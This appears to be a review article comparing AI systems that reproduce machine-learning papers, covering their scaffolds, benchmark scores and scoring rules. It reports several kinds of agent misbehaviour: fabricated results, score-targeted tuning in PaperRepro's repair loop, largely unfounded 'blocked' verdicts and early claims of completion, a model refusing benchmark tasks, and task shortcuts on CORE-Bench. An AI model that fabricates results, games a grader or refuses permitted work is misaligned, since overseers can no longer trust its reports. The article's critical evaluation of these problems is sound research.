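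PaperCoder, the system that Seo and colleagues built for papers, also borrows its stages from software development, but it gives the model the whole paper at every stage:

1. **Planning.** The model summarises what it has to implement, lists the files and how they fit together, decides the order in which to write them, and puts the paper's settings in a configuration file.
2. **Analysis.** For each file, it works out the inputs, the outputs and any constraints that the paper imposes.
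3. **Coding.** It writes the files one at a time, with the plan, the analysis and the files it has already written in view.

PaperCoder doesn't run the code it writes. With OpenAI's o3-mini as its backbone model, it costs about $0.90 per paper.

### Ninety papers

Seo and colleagues compared the three systems on Paper2CodeBench, a set of 90 papers with public code from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. A judge model, also o3-mini, read each generated repository alongside the paper and the authors' code, criticised the implementation of each component, and scored the repository from 1 to 5. Seo and colleagues also tested two simple alternatives, in which the model writes everything from one prompt containing either the abstract or the full paper.

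The table gives the scores for the 30 papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the average code length across all 90 papers.

| System | Score out of 5 | Length of code (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, abstract only | 2.43 | 3,377 |
| MetaGPT | 2.75 | 5,405 |
| ChatDev | 2.97 | 6,151 |
| One prompt, full paper | 3.28 | 3,846 |
| PaperCoder | 3.72 | 14,343 |

A single prompt containing the full paper outperformed both software-development systems and produced less code. Its lead over ChatDev is small but probably real, since it is about twice the standard error (the variation that chance would typically produce). Dividing the work among agents playing a company's staff didn't help here and may have hurt the results.

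Seo and colleagues suggest that PaperCoder did better than ChatDev and MetaGPT because it studies the whole paper before writing anything, while those systems expand a short description. This is plausible, because an agent can drop some of the paper's detail each time it restates the task for another. But the researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis and didn't test it separately.

When PaperCoder's steps were added to a single prompt one at a time, an overall plan raised the score from 3.28 to 3.40. Adding an architecture design then lowered it to 3.13, and it recovered to 3.60 only when the model also had to decide the order of the files. So a step that makes sense in software development can make a reproduction worse if the steps around it are missing.

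Seo and colleagues also asked first authors to rank anonymous repositories for their own papers, using a separate set of 21 papers. PaperCoder came first on average in two separate rankings. In one, its average rank was 1.13, while ChatDev and MetaGPT tied at 2.43. In the other, PaperCoder averaged 1.22, the single prompt with the full paper 2.09, and the prompt with only the abstract 2.70. The first authors never ranked the single prompt against ChatDev or MetaGPT, so the finding that the single prompt beat those two systems comes only from the judge model.

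The judge may not check the method very closely. On a sample of 30 papers, PaperCoder's average score was 4.26. When Seo and colleagues deleted the methodology section from each paper, the average fell only to 3.75. Other sections may still have described parts of the method, but 3.75 is a high score for code written without the main description of what to implement.

Seo and colleagues ran all 90 repositories that PaperCoder generated, and only four finished without an error. In 51 of the others, the problem was a missing software library or a failed import, which is usually easy to fix. They repaired five repositories by hand, changing less than 1% of the lines on average, and four then reproduced at least some of the paper's results. The fifth probably had the wrong loss function, because the paper had described the function too simply.

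### When the code has to run

Zhao, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoReproduce*, put more weight on running the code. Their benchmark, ReproduceBench, asks agents to reproduce one experiment from each of 13 papers in different areas of machine learning, such as video prediction and medical imaging. They cleaned up and ran the authors' code for every paper, and the agent's target is the result of that run. The agent also gets data-preparation code if the dataset isn't a standard one.

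AutoReproduce has one agent that studies the target paper and another that writes the code. It searches the papers that the target paper cites for details the target paper leaves out. It also runs its code on a small sample of the data, reads the errors and edits the faulty lines, for up to 20 attempts at each stage.

For each program, Zhao and colleagues calculated how far its result was from the target:

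gap = |target − agent's result| ÷ the larger of the two

If the reference code has an error of 0.1 and the agent's program has an error of 0.3, the gap is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 67%. A program that beats the reference code also has a gap, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. A program that doesn't run has a gap of 100%.

The average gap therefore mixes two questions: whether the programs ran, and how close they came if they did. The rule for failures makes it possible to separate them:

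average gap = share that failed + share that ran × gap among those that ran

Each system made 39 attempts, three at each paper. With GPT-4o as its backbone, AutoReproduce had an average gap of 41.77%, and 23.08% of its programs failed. A failed program counts as a 100% gap, so failures added 23.08 points to the average. The other 18.69 points came from the 76.92% of programs that ran, so their average gap was 18.69 ÷ 76.92, or about 24%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other systems.

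| System | Backbone | Programs that ran | Average gap | Gap among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | GPT-4o | 2.56% (1 of 39) | 99.62% | 85% |
| Agent Laboratory | GPT-4o | 23.08% (9) | 82.31% | 23% |
| PaperCoder | o3-mini | 17.94% (7) | 89.23% | 40% |
| AutoReproduce | GPT-4o | 76.92% (30) | 41.77% | 24% |
| AutoReproduce | o3-mini | 92.31% (36) | 24.31% | 18% |

Agent Laboratory is a team of agents that acts as a research assistant. When its programs ran, they came about as close to the target as AutoReproduce's did with the same backbone model. The nine that ran may have been for the easier papers, so this doesn't prove that the two systems are equally accurate. But almost all of the difference between their average gaps from the target comes from how often the code ran.

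Only one of ChatDev's 39 programs ran at all, which does not fit the idea that software agents write working code but miss the paper's method. One possible reason is that ChatDev was designed for a different sort of program. *Think-on-Process* lists the software libraries in ChatDev's testing environment, which include tools for drawing windows, editing images and building websites, but none for training neural networks. Zhao and colleagues found that most errors in the code from PaperCoder and AutoReproduce came from passing data of the wrong shape between parts of a network, which is hard to get right without trying the code on real data.

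Without the steps that run and revise the code, the average gap of AutoReproduce with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 31.62% to 88.78%, about the same as PaperCoder's. Yet a judge model that read the code gave it almost the same score as before (68.32 out of 100, compared with 69.97). This test used only one attempt per paper, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. PaperCoder's low rate of working programs is therefore probably due more to the lack of any debugging than to a poor understanding of the papers.

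### Judging against the paper or the code

Scores on ReproduceBench depend heavily on what the judge compares the program with. Zhao and colleagues tried three methods, all with OpenAI's o1 as the judge, scoring from 0 to 100.

| System and backbone | Paper only | Reference code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, GPT-4o | 57 | 33 | 43 |
| AutoReproduce, GPT-4o | 82 | 42 | 56 |
| PaperCoder, o3-mini | 90 | 48 | 60 |
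| AutoReproduce, o3-mini | 91 | 58 | 75 |

In the first method, the judge extracts five key points from the paper and checks the program against each. This tends to inflate scores, because a paper describes its method in general terms and a program can fit the description but get the details wrong. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that agents often reproduced a network's overall design but got a setting wrong, such as how far a filter moves across an image at each step.

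When a judge compares an agent's program with the reference code, the agent can lose points for missing choices in that code that the paper never mentions. The judge may also mark down an equally good program just because it is organised differently.

The third method gives the judge both the key points and the reference code, which shows what each point means in practice. When AutoReproduce and PaperCoder both run on o3-mini, they are practically tied if the judge uses only the paper, but 15 points apart under the third method.

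Paper2CodeBench has the same problem. When the judge had only the paper, PaperCoder scored 4.73 out of 5 on the ICML papers, almost as high as the original authors' own code, which scored 4.80. PaperCoder scored only 3.72 when the judge could see the authors' code, which suggests that the gap between the two is larger than the first two scores indicate.

Zhao and colleagues also had five students grade programs. The students' grades agreed best with the third method (correlations of 0.78 to 0.83) and worst with the first (0.37 to 0.52). However, the students could see the reference code and were told to treat it as the absolute standard, so they were likely to agree more with judges that were also given it.

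### How much the early comparisons prove

GPT-4o and o3-mini are now old models. ReproduceBench doesn't give every system the same model, so comparing ChatDev with PaperCoder there mixes a difference in scaffolds with a difference in models. ChatDev and AutoReproduce both used GPT-4o, so comparing them is fairer, and AutoReproduce's programs ran 30 times as often as ChatDev's. But AutoReproduce is specialised to look up related papers and to test its code on the experiment's data, though any general coding agent can now do the latter.

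PaperCoder and its judge also used the same model on Paper2CodeBench, and a model may give higher scores to code that resembles its own. To check this, Seo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the programs for 30 of the papers. Its scores ranked the programs in a similar order to the original judge's (a rank correlation of 0.73), so this bias is unlikely to explain PaperCoder's large lead.

A bigger concern is that each team tested its system on a benchmark it had made itself, and each system came first on its own team's benchmark. PaperCoder, which won easily on Paper2CodeBench, produced fewer working programs on ReproduceBench than Agent Laboratory did. This could have happened without either team doing anything improper, because people who build a system and a benchmark together naturally have the same idea of good work for both. For Paper2CodeBench that was readable and complete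 code, and for ReproduceBench it was code that runs.

Seo and colleagues used PaperBench Code-Dev, an independent code-only test from OpenAI, to compare PaperCoder with IterativeAgent, a general scaffold that tells the model to work in small steps until its time runs out. With o3-mini, PaperCoder scored 45.1% and IterativeAgent 16.4%. With the stronger o1, IterativeAgent scored 43.3% and PaperCoder 38.3%, but IterativeAgent cost about $400 per paper, compared with about $9 for PaperCoder. PaperCoder had only one run, but the o1 result is early evidence that a capable model with enough time does not need a specialised plan.

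### General coding agents against specialised scaffolds

Modern coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are a more useful test than ChatDev, because programmers use them and they run and correct their own code. *DeepCode* (2025) compared all three with a specialised system, also called DeepCode, on five PaperBench papers. The system turns the paper into a detailed blueprint, writes the files in order while keeping a short summary of each, and then runs and repairs the result.

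Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepCode scored 85%, Claude Code 59% and Cursor 58%. Codex scored 40%, but it used a different model. DeepCode's lead over Claude Code varied a lot between papers. On a paper about how language models work internally, DeepCode scored 89% and Claude Code 82%. On one about approximating probability distributions, DeepCode scored 85% and Claude Code 38%.

Part of DeepCode's advantage comes from its file summaries, which help it remember what its earlier files contain. An agent needs to do this when writing any large program, not just when reproducing a paper. When DeepCode's developers replaced the summaries with a rule that dropped the oldest messages, its scores on three papers fell from 70–92% to 33–43%. Retrieving code from related projects, which is closer to how a researcher works, made almost no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

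Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRepro*, used the same five papers. Their system revises its plan after each round of coding, in case the code differs from what the plan assumed. With GPT-5.4, it scored 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for DeepCode, 66.5% for Cursor and 61.0% for Codex. This is weaker evidence about scaffolds, because Song and colleagues don't say which models Cursor and Codex used. But a difference in models may not explain the whole gap, because DeepRepro still scored 77.6% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, did everything after the initial plan.

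The systems also score higher on these five papers than they would on the full set. DeepRepro averaged 75.1% across all 20 PaperBench papers, which means it averaged about 72% on the other 15. Both comparisons graded the code without running it, so they don't show whether the specialised systems would have got better results from the experiments.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, using the full version of PaperBench, which also grades whether the code runs in a fresh environment and what results it produces. In their system, AiScientist, one agent assigns reading, planning, coding and experiments to specialist agents, which keep their notes, plans and logs in shared files. Every system tested had a day and one graphics processor for each paper.

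| Backbone | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | AiScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.3% | 20.6% | 30.5% |
| GLM-5 | 22.6% | 22.4% | 33.7% |

AiScientist beat both general scaffolds, BasicAgent and IterativeAgent, on all 20 papers with either model. It also cost less than IterativeAgent ($16 per paper compared with $27 when both used Gemini 3 Flash). But both general scaffolds are simple research scaffolds, and a commercial coding agent might have done better with the same models. AiScientist's PaperBench score fell by 6.4 points without the shared files. Chen and colleagues also used it for machine-learning competitions, where there is no paper to follow, and it did well.

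The score that Hu and colleagues report for ReproAgent isn't comparable with the scores they set it against, because it covers code alone and the others cover the full benchmark. ReproAgent scored 39.7% with Gemini 3 Flash, while the full-benchmark scores, reported by Chen and colleagues, were 30.5% for AiScientist, 20.6% for IterativeAgent and 19.3% for BasicAgent. With o1, a code-only score of 40% predicted a full score of only about 23%. If Gemini is similar, ReproAgent's full score would be lower than AiScientist's, despite its apparent lead of nine points.

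The tests in which Hu and colleagues removed parts of ReproAgent are more reliable, because the model and grading stayed the same. ReproAgent extracts a list of requirements from the paper, assigns each to a file and checks the finished code against the list. Its score fell from 39.7% to 25.6% without the list, and to 21.6% without evidence from related code. The complete system did best on all 20 papers, but each version was run only once per paper.

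Given a paper about adapting an image classifier by adding a learned pattern to its input, the version without the list produced code that looked complete but left out several of the older methods and experimental variations that the paper compares. A general coding agent could make the same mistake, since a missing comparison doesn't cause a crash.

Liu, Pham and Yoon (2026), in *PaperCompiler*, found a similar benefit from explicit requirements. For each requirement, their system also records which simplifications would weaken the method. They reran PaperCoder on all 90 papers with the same model, inputs and judge. Compared with the original authors' code, PaperCoder's output scored 3.65 and PaperCompiler's 4.15. One of the papers builds a network layer with a component for each valid way of grouping a set of indices. PaperCompiler's code went through every grouping, while PaperCoder's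 kept only one and so lost most of the layer.

Specialisation still seems to help, at least with the models in these tests, all of which predate GPT-6 Astra. The comparison by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence because it includes running the experiments. It found a gain of about 10 or 11 points. The gains of 20 points or more come from code-only grading of five papers. In nearly every case, the people who measured the gain had also built the winning system.

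An exception is SA-Bench, where Hu and colleagues compared scaffolds that other people had built. PaperCoder did slightly better than OpenHands when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but worse when both used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its advantage was much smaller and less consistent than developers report for their own scaffolds, though PaperCoder is an early system and the time limit was short.

A better model can make up for a general-purpose scaffold. Chen and colleagues also ran Codex with GPT-5.5 on the full PaperBench for reference. It scored 29.5%, almost the same as AiScientist with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, but cost about twice as much per paper.

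## Where can an agent find the details a paper omits?

Even a strong model in a good scaffold needs the details that a paper leaves out. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort these details by where an agent could find them. They start with all the decisions a programmer must make to write a paper's code, and call a decision tacit if the agent can't determine it correctly from the paper alone but could with richer resources. They define four levels of resources, and each level includes the ones above it in this table.

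| Level | What it adds | A decision it could settle | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₀ | The paper | A learning rate that the paper states | Not tacit |
| R₁ | The papers it cites, with their code | How to build a component that the authors took from an earlier system | Relational |
| R₂ | Feedback from running the agent's own attempt | How to arrange the dimensions of a block of data | Somatic |
| R₃ | Code from the wider field, with feedback from running it | The field's standard way of preparing data | Collective |

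R ⊢ d means that the agent can correctly determine decision d from resources R, and R ⊬ d means that it can't. A decision is tacit if R₀ ⊬ d and R₃ ⊢ d. Its type depends on the first level of resources that is enough to determine it. For example, a decision is somatic if R₁ ⊬ d but R₂ ⊢ d.

Whether an omitted detail is tacit depends on the agent. A model that learned a field's habits in training may need no help with a choice that another model can't work out alone. A choice counts as correct if it matches the authors' own code, so an agent without that code can't confirm that its choice is right.

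The names of the three types come from the sociologist Harry Collins, but their meanings have since changed. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviews of his book on tacit knowledge, Collins calls the relational type the key to separating the three. Relational knowledge is what people could write down if somebody made the effort. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, which a rider can do but not describe. Taber (2013) explains in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, that collective knowledge belongs to a society and not to any individual in it.

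By that standard, nearly everything that Li and colleagues recover is relational. A training schedule fits on one line of a settings file, and an agent that reads an error log isn't using a bodily skill. Even what they call collective knowledge ends up as a list of written rules. Their version is more useful for building agents, because it shows the builder where to look. But the borrowed names make the recovered details sound harder to put into words than they are.

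### Code from cited papers

Zhao and colleagues' system, AutoReproduce, looks for missing details in what they call the paper's lineage. One agent picks the three most relevant papers from the reference list, giving priority to those whose methods are baselines in the paper's main experiment. It downloads and summarises them, then copies any code repositories they link to. A second agent selects the relevant files, pairs them with the summaries, and uses the pairs as examples when it writes the new code. If a cited paper has no public code, the agent has only the summary to work from.

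The average gap between AutoReproduce's results and the reference results was 31.62% with paper lineage and 39.59% without it. The test covered only 13 papers, with one attempt at each, and a program that crashes counts as a gap of 100%. Getting one crashed program to match its target would therefore lower the average by 7.7 points, almost the whole difference. However, the other measures also improved with lineage. A judge model's score for the code rose from 63 to 70 out of 100, and in a separate test on PaperBench Code-Dev, which doesn't require the code to run, the score rose from 44.1% to 48.5%.

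The main risk of borrowing code from a cited paper is that the new paper may have changed the part the agent copies. To limit this risk, Li and colleagues' PaperRepro system sorts the components of the cited paper's code into those to reuse unchanged, those to adapt, and those to write from scratch. If several cited papers offer the same component, the system scores each candidate by its paper's relevance and adds 0.15 if the code needs no changes.

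One example is a system that recommends products using images and text. It needs a graph linking each product to the most similar ones, and two cited papers have code for this. FREEDOM builds the graph once and scores 0.60. LATTICE has a version that changes during training and would need adapting, and it scores 0.37. PaperRepro chose FREEDOM's version, which is consistent with the recommendation system's own code.

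In recommendation and time-series forecasting, where many papers vary a shared design, more than 70% of PaperRepro's first draft came from the code of cited papers. An agent would have much less code to copy when reproducing a paper with few similar ones. The bonus for unchanged code could also lead the agent to keep an older method where the new paper departs from it.

### Feedback from running the code

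An agent can settle some choices by running the program, without referring to the published result. If two blocks of data have incompatible shapes, the program stops. If the training loss grows without limit, the learning rate or the loss function is probably wrong. AutoReproduce and PaperRepro both use this kind of feedback.

PaperRepro also uses the scores. In each round, the agent receives its current results and a set of reference results, proposes a cause for any shortfall and edits the code. It stops when the program's result is close enough to the official one or it runs out of attempts. The benchmark then grades the finished program on how close it is to the official result, so the agent has been directly optimizing the measure it is graded on.

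Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy, but a program that follows it faithfully gets 77% because the paper didn't mention a warm-up period. Adding the warm-up might raise the score to 80%, but so might training for twice as long or using a larger network. The loop would stop after any of these changes, so a match is ambiguous, as it was for the Milky Way's old stars, and doesn't show that the agent found the omitted detail.

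There is some evidence that PaperRepro does more than tune. Three experts in each area rated how faithfully its code followed the paper's method, and their average score was 8.45 out of 10, compared with 6.23 for AutoReproduce. The benchmark tests every paper on two datasets, so an easy safeguard against tuning would be to let the agent revise its code using the score on one dataset and grade it only on the other.

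### The common practice of a field

Some conventions don't appear in any one paper's citations. PaperRepro looks for these by reproducing many papers and comparing what worked:

1. It groups papers whose methods have similar implementations.
2. It reproduces every paper in a group, using cited code and feedback from running.
3. A language model looks for patterns that recur. A pattern becomes a rule only if it appears in roughly half the group's papers or more and reliably improves results on a separate set of papers.
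4. For a new paper, the agent receives the rules from the groups closest to it.

The system goes through its training papers three times. For recommendation with images and text, the first pass produced basic engineering rules, such as keeping all the data on the same processor. The second added training tricks, such as ways to normalise the graph, and the third added broader advice on simplifying the model's design.

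Li and colleagues used 191 papers to learn the rules, 30 to select them and 40 recent ones for testing. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average gap on the test papers was 10.04%. They also removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without code from cited papers | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without rules from the wider field | 36.88% | 38.66% |
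| Without filtering the cited papers for relevance | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Without revision after running | 49.55% | 52.33% |

Revising the code after running it matters most, but this step both repairs crashes and recovers choices the paper omits, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Since a crash again counts as a gap of 100%, repairs could account for much of the effect. Removing the relevance filter did more harm than removing the cited code, possibly because irrelevant examples are worse than none. But the filter also determines how the system groups papers, so removing it damages the rules as well.

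The documentation also has gaps. The appendix lists test papers on filling in missing time-series data and on graphs that change over time, but the main results table has no row for either task. The table also has rows for two other graph tasks that the appendix doesn't describe. The code was due for release only after the paper's acceptance, so readers of this version can't check which papers produced the 10.04%.

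A rule drawn from common practice can also be wrong for a particular paper. For example, the five popular PPO packages depart from the published objective, and an agent that learned from them would have copied that difference.

### Details that the agent reads and then loses

Sometimes the detail an agent misses is in the paper. The agents studying the Milky Way read about the parallax correction but didn't apply it. Such a detail isn't tacit under the formal definition, because the paper states it, but the resulting program is just as wrong as if the paper had omitted it. The risk is greater on longer jobs, since an agent may write the relevant file hours after reading the relevant sentence.

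ReproAgent, the system by Hu and colleagues, deals with this by keeping a written contract throughout the job. One entry in their example covers elastic weight consolidation, a way to stop a model from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. The method adds this penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is one of the model's weights, θ*ᵢ is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ measures how much that weight mattered for the old task. The entry quotes the paper's formula and turns it into three requirements: calculate F from the original model, add the penalty to the loss, and set λ to 10,000 by default.

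Every entry must belong to a planned piece of work, have an assigned file, be cited in that file, and receive a verdict from a reviewing step. The verdict can be that the code passes, lacks the requirement, has it in the wrong place, or contradicts the paper. Failing any of these checks leads to a targeted repair. In effect, the agent writes the kind of specification that a software benchmark would supply.

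The second part of the contract attaches code from related repositories to each piece of work. In the tests with Gemini 3 Flash, removing either part lowered the score much more on some papers than on others.

| Paper | Complete contract | Without requirements | Without related code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-specific Masks | 53.8% | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Bridging Data Gaps | 50.6% | 38.4% | 13.9% |
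| PINN (neural networks for physics equations) | 61.3% | 53.3% | 52.2% |
| What Will My Model Forget | 16.8% | 10.7% | 8.4% |

The physics paper lost little in either case, probably because its methods are common and the model already knew how to write them. Bridging Data Gaps lost most of its score without related code. But according to Hu and colleagues, the agent then had trouble with file layout, data handling, the connections between experiments and the naming of output files. These are mostly ordinary software conventions that matter for a usable repository, but recovering them is different from recovering an unstated part of the method.

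The related code can also be barely relevant. For elastic weight consolidation, the published example is the opening lines of a generic network layer, with nothing about the penalty or how to calculate F. ReproAgent matched it on terms such as "in_features" and gave it the maximum confidence of 1.0. So the drop in scores without related code is good evidence that examples help an agent build a repository, but weaker evidence that they supply what the paper left out.

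### Publishing more than a paper

Authors could save agents much of this searching by publishing more. Liu and colleagues propose to replace the paper with a package of files in four parts:

- **Logic:** the claims, the method, and the experiment that would test each claim.
- **Code:** the core code or the whole repository, with every setting explained and the software versions listed.
- **History:** a tree of the decisions made during the research, including the failed attempts and what the researchers learned from them.
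- **Evidence:** the raw results behind each claim.

When a researcher works with a coding agent, a program can build the package as the work proceeds. At the end of each session, it extracts decisions and results from the conversation and labels each as coming from the person or the agent. For existing papers, a second program compiles a package from whatever is available.

To test the packages, Liu and colleagues took 15 PaperBench papers with public code and set ten reproduction tasks for each. One agent had only the package, and the other had the paper and its repository. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same budget, and a judge model graded their work blind. With hard tasks weighted three times as heavily as easy ones, the agents with packages met 64.4% of the requirements and the others met 57.4%. The lead was 4.9 points on easy tasks and 8.5 on hard ones.

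The comparison is seriously flawed because the packages were compiled from PaperBench's expert rubric as well as the paper and the repository, and the judge graded both agents on requirements from that same rubric. The rubric contains settings that the paper omits, so the agent with the packages had extra information about what the judge would check. A fairer test would give the other agent the same details as plain text, or compile the packages without the rubric. The experiment shows that agents do better with more of the relevant details, but it provides little evidence about whether the package's structure helps.

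Some of the gain had nothing to do with missing details. On one paper about reinforcement learning, the agent with the package rewrote the code to use a different library, which cut memory use from 30.8 to 1.8 gigabytes. It trained 17 models. The other agent struggled to get the original code working and managed three training attempts.

The package didn't always help. Liu and colleagues count eight wins, five ties and two losses, but their per-paper scores put the package behind on five papers, two of them by margins small enough to call ties. For another paper, the text reports a 6.1-point lead for the package, while the table shows it 5.8 points behind. The package's overall advantage is a little smaller if all 15 papers count equally, since the average score is then 61.6% with the package and 56.0% without it.

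On two of the papers where the agent with the package scored slightly lower, the original repository already had training scripts that ran. The largest deficit, 10.7 points in the table, was on a paper where the agent with the package invented results, reporting identical accuracy for every configuration. Two agents without packages also invented results. The experimenters had removed the expected numbers from the instructions, but they were still in the papers and in the packages' evidence folders, so agents with and without packages could find them.

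A record of failed attempts can also hurt an agent's results. In a separate test on five open-ended research tasks, the agents with packages made useful progress sooner on all five but finished behind on two. On one of these two, the agent kept to a design recommended in the record, while the other agent found a better idea that wasn't in it.

### What nobody can look up

Some decisions can't be recovered at any level. If an experiment used 16 randomly chosen training images per category and nobody kept the list, an agent can't reconstruct it from the cited papers or the field's usual practices. Such a decision isn't tacit under the formal definition, because R₃ doesn't determine it. An agent could therefore recover all of a paper's tacit knowledge in this sense and still be unable to repeat the experiment.

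Unreported departures from normal practice are worse, because searching leads the agent away from the answer. In the FiLM example, cited code would probably lack the unreported sigmoid, so an agent that read it would become more confident in the wrong version.

A paper's authors may still know the details it omits. The four levels don't include authors as a source, although Raff had much more success reproducing papers whose authors answered his questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a package compiled from a finished paper has the same omissions as the paper, so researchers have to record the missing choices during the research.

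### When to report a gap

An agent can report a gap only if it notices one. *PRAXIS* (2026), which studies tacit knowledge in specialised software, describes an agent that didn't know two unwritten rules its code had to follow. It never looked for them, and its reasoning contained no hint that anything was missing. It confidently submitted well-organised code that failed every test. Ordinary software has tacit knowledge too, but in this case the tests exposed the error, whereas an agent reproducing a paper could make the same mistake and never find out.

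Making the agent fill in a form can partly help by showing which details are missing. When PaperRepro reads a paper, it has to complete fields for the optimiser, learning rate, schedule, batch size and so on, and it is instructed to write "unknown" instead of guessing. The form reveals only omissions in the fields it includes. PaperRepro's instructions are less strict at the repair stage, where an agent with insufficient evidence should state its uncertainty but still propose the smallest safe change.

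When an agent can't find a missing detail in any source, its response should depend on how the choice affects the result. If the plausible options all give about the same result, it can pick one and record the choice. If they change the number but not the conclusion, it should report the range. For the old stars of the Milky Way, it would give the range from all twelve analyses along with the main finding. If the options lead to different conclusions, and the only reason to prefer one is that it matches the published number, the agent should leave the question open and say which detail would settle it. If testing the options would take too many resources, it should label its choice as an untested assumption.

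If an agent can report a detail as missing without doing much work, the report can become an excuse to stop, as the mostly unfounded "blocked" verdicts in RECLAIM showed. A useful report therefore lists where the agent looked and which options it ran. ReproAgent records some of this information, which the final score doesn't show. It lists the choices the agent inferred for each file, and its log keeps the requirements still unresolved after the last repair.

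## How large is the difference in scores now, and what explains it?

When PaperBench came out in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in its main test, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Starace and colleagues gave each model up to 12 hours for each of the 20 papers, but all except Claude often stopped early, saying that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. IterativeAgent, which didn't let the models stop early, raised o1's score to 24.4%, but Claude scored only 16.1% with it.

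People did better than o1 when they had enough time. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After 48 hours of work, the best attempts at three of these papers averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison favours the people, because it uses their best attempt at each paper but the average of o1's runs, and because they could use AI assistants. Even so, they earned less than half the marks, so a score far below 100% doesn't show that an agent is worse than an expert.

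There is little newer evidence from the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues report later scores of up to 33.7%, although *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a survey published in September 2026, found none. Other teams report much higher scores, but they graded only the code. None of these results are for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, and no people have attempted all 20 papers, so it isn't clear whether agents have caught up with the experts of 2025.

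### Scores on PaperBenchX

The results in *PAPERBENCHX* cover recent models. They come from ten combinations of model and scaffold, each tried on all 93 tasks, and the table shows four of these combinations. Modelling covers the scientific set-up and its settings, execution covers whether the simulation ran properly and left the required records, and validation covers whether the analysed results support the original paper's claim.

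| Model | Average score | Tasks fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Average of all ten | 49.3% | 8 | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the tasks, and Opus 5 did those in its place, so its row is partly Opus 5's work.

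Choosing the best of the ten agents for each task would still give only 22 full reproductions out of 93, because none of them fully reproduced the other 71.

The low number of full reproductions follows partly from the weights. GPT-6 Astra's average of 59.1% is much closer to its validation score than to the other two, which implies that validation carries roughly two-thirds of the marks. (This is approximate, because the weights differ between tasks.) An agent with perfect modelling and execution would then need more than 85% on validation to pass the 90% threshold:

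1/3 + (2/3 × 0.85) = 0.90

Few runs came near that. Wu and colleagues counted 304 runs that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution. Those runs averaged 58% on validation, and only 53 were full reproductions.

### The same work under two scoring rules

The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on PaperBenchX. The 21-point difference is meaningless because the SWE-Bench Pro score counts only tasks on which every test passed, while the PaperBenchX score includes partial credit.

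GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero2Repo show how much the scoring rule matters. The model solved 88% of the tasks and narrowly failed the other two, so it passed an average of 99.8% of the tests per task. The same model also ran in the same scaffold on PaperBenchX, so its scores on the two benchmarks can be compared under each rule.

| Rule | Zero2Repo | PaperBenchX | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks completed | 88% | 14% | 74 points |
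| Average partial credit | 99.8% | 59% | 41 points |

The difference is large under either rule, but neither 74 nor 41 points measures how much harder reproduction is than software development. A program can pass most of its tests by getting the ordinary features right, whereas two-thirds of the marks on PaperBenchX may depend on the final results. Benchmark makers also choose how hard their tasks are, so either kind of work could look harder depending on which benchmarks are compared. GPT-6 Astra scores 53.3% on FrontierCode. The best Gemini 4 score that Google DeepMind reports on SWE-sweep is 9.6%, lower than the share of PaperBenchX tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed.

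A comparison with people would avoid some of this. For software, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Nobody has published an equivalent result for current models on PaperBench or PaperBenchX. The 2025 experiment compared people with o1, which is now an old model, and the experts who wrote the PaperBenchX solutions did so as task designers rather than as test subjects.

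### When the agent has the authors' code

CORE-Bench is the closest thing to a control, because the agent gets the authors' code and only has to make it run. If old software libraries, long instructions or unfamiliar projects were the main reason reproduction is hard, agents should struggle on CORE-Bench too. In 2024 they did, and the best score on the hardest version was 21%. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a model from late 2025 reached 78%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

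Shortcuts in the tasks don't explain the high scores, because agents also scored high on a corrected version of the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues went through the agents' logs and found the 20 tasks with shortcuts. They also found problems in 15 tasks, including wrong answers in the key, badly worded questions and tasks that nobody could solve. These faults had been hard to see earlier because weaker agents seldom got far enough to run into them. After corrections, removals and the addition of ten new tasks, the benchmark had 39 tasks. The top agent solved all of them, and several others missed only one.

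Familiarity with the original fields does not fully explain the agents' success. Nadgir and colleagues made 19 more tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, and two of the twelve agents they tried solved all of them. With so few tasks, the true success rate could be well below 100%, but the results show no sign that performance collapses outside the fields for which developers had tuned their agents.

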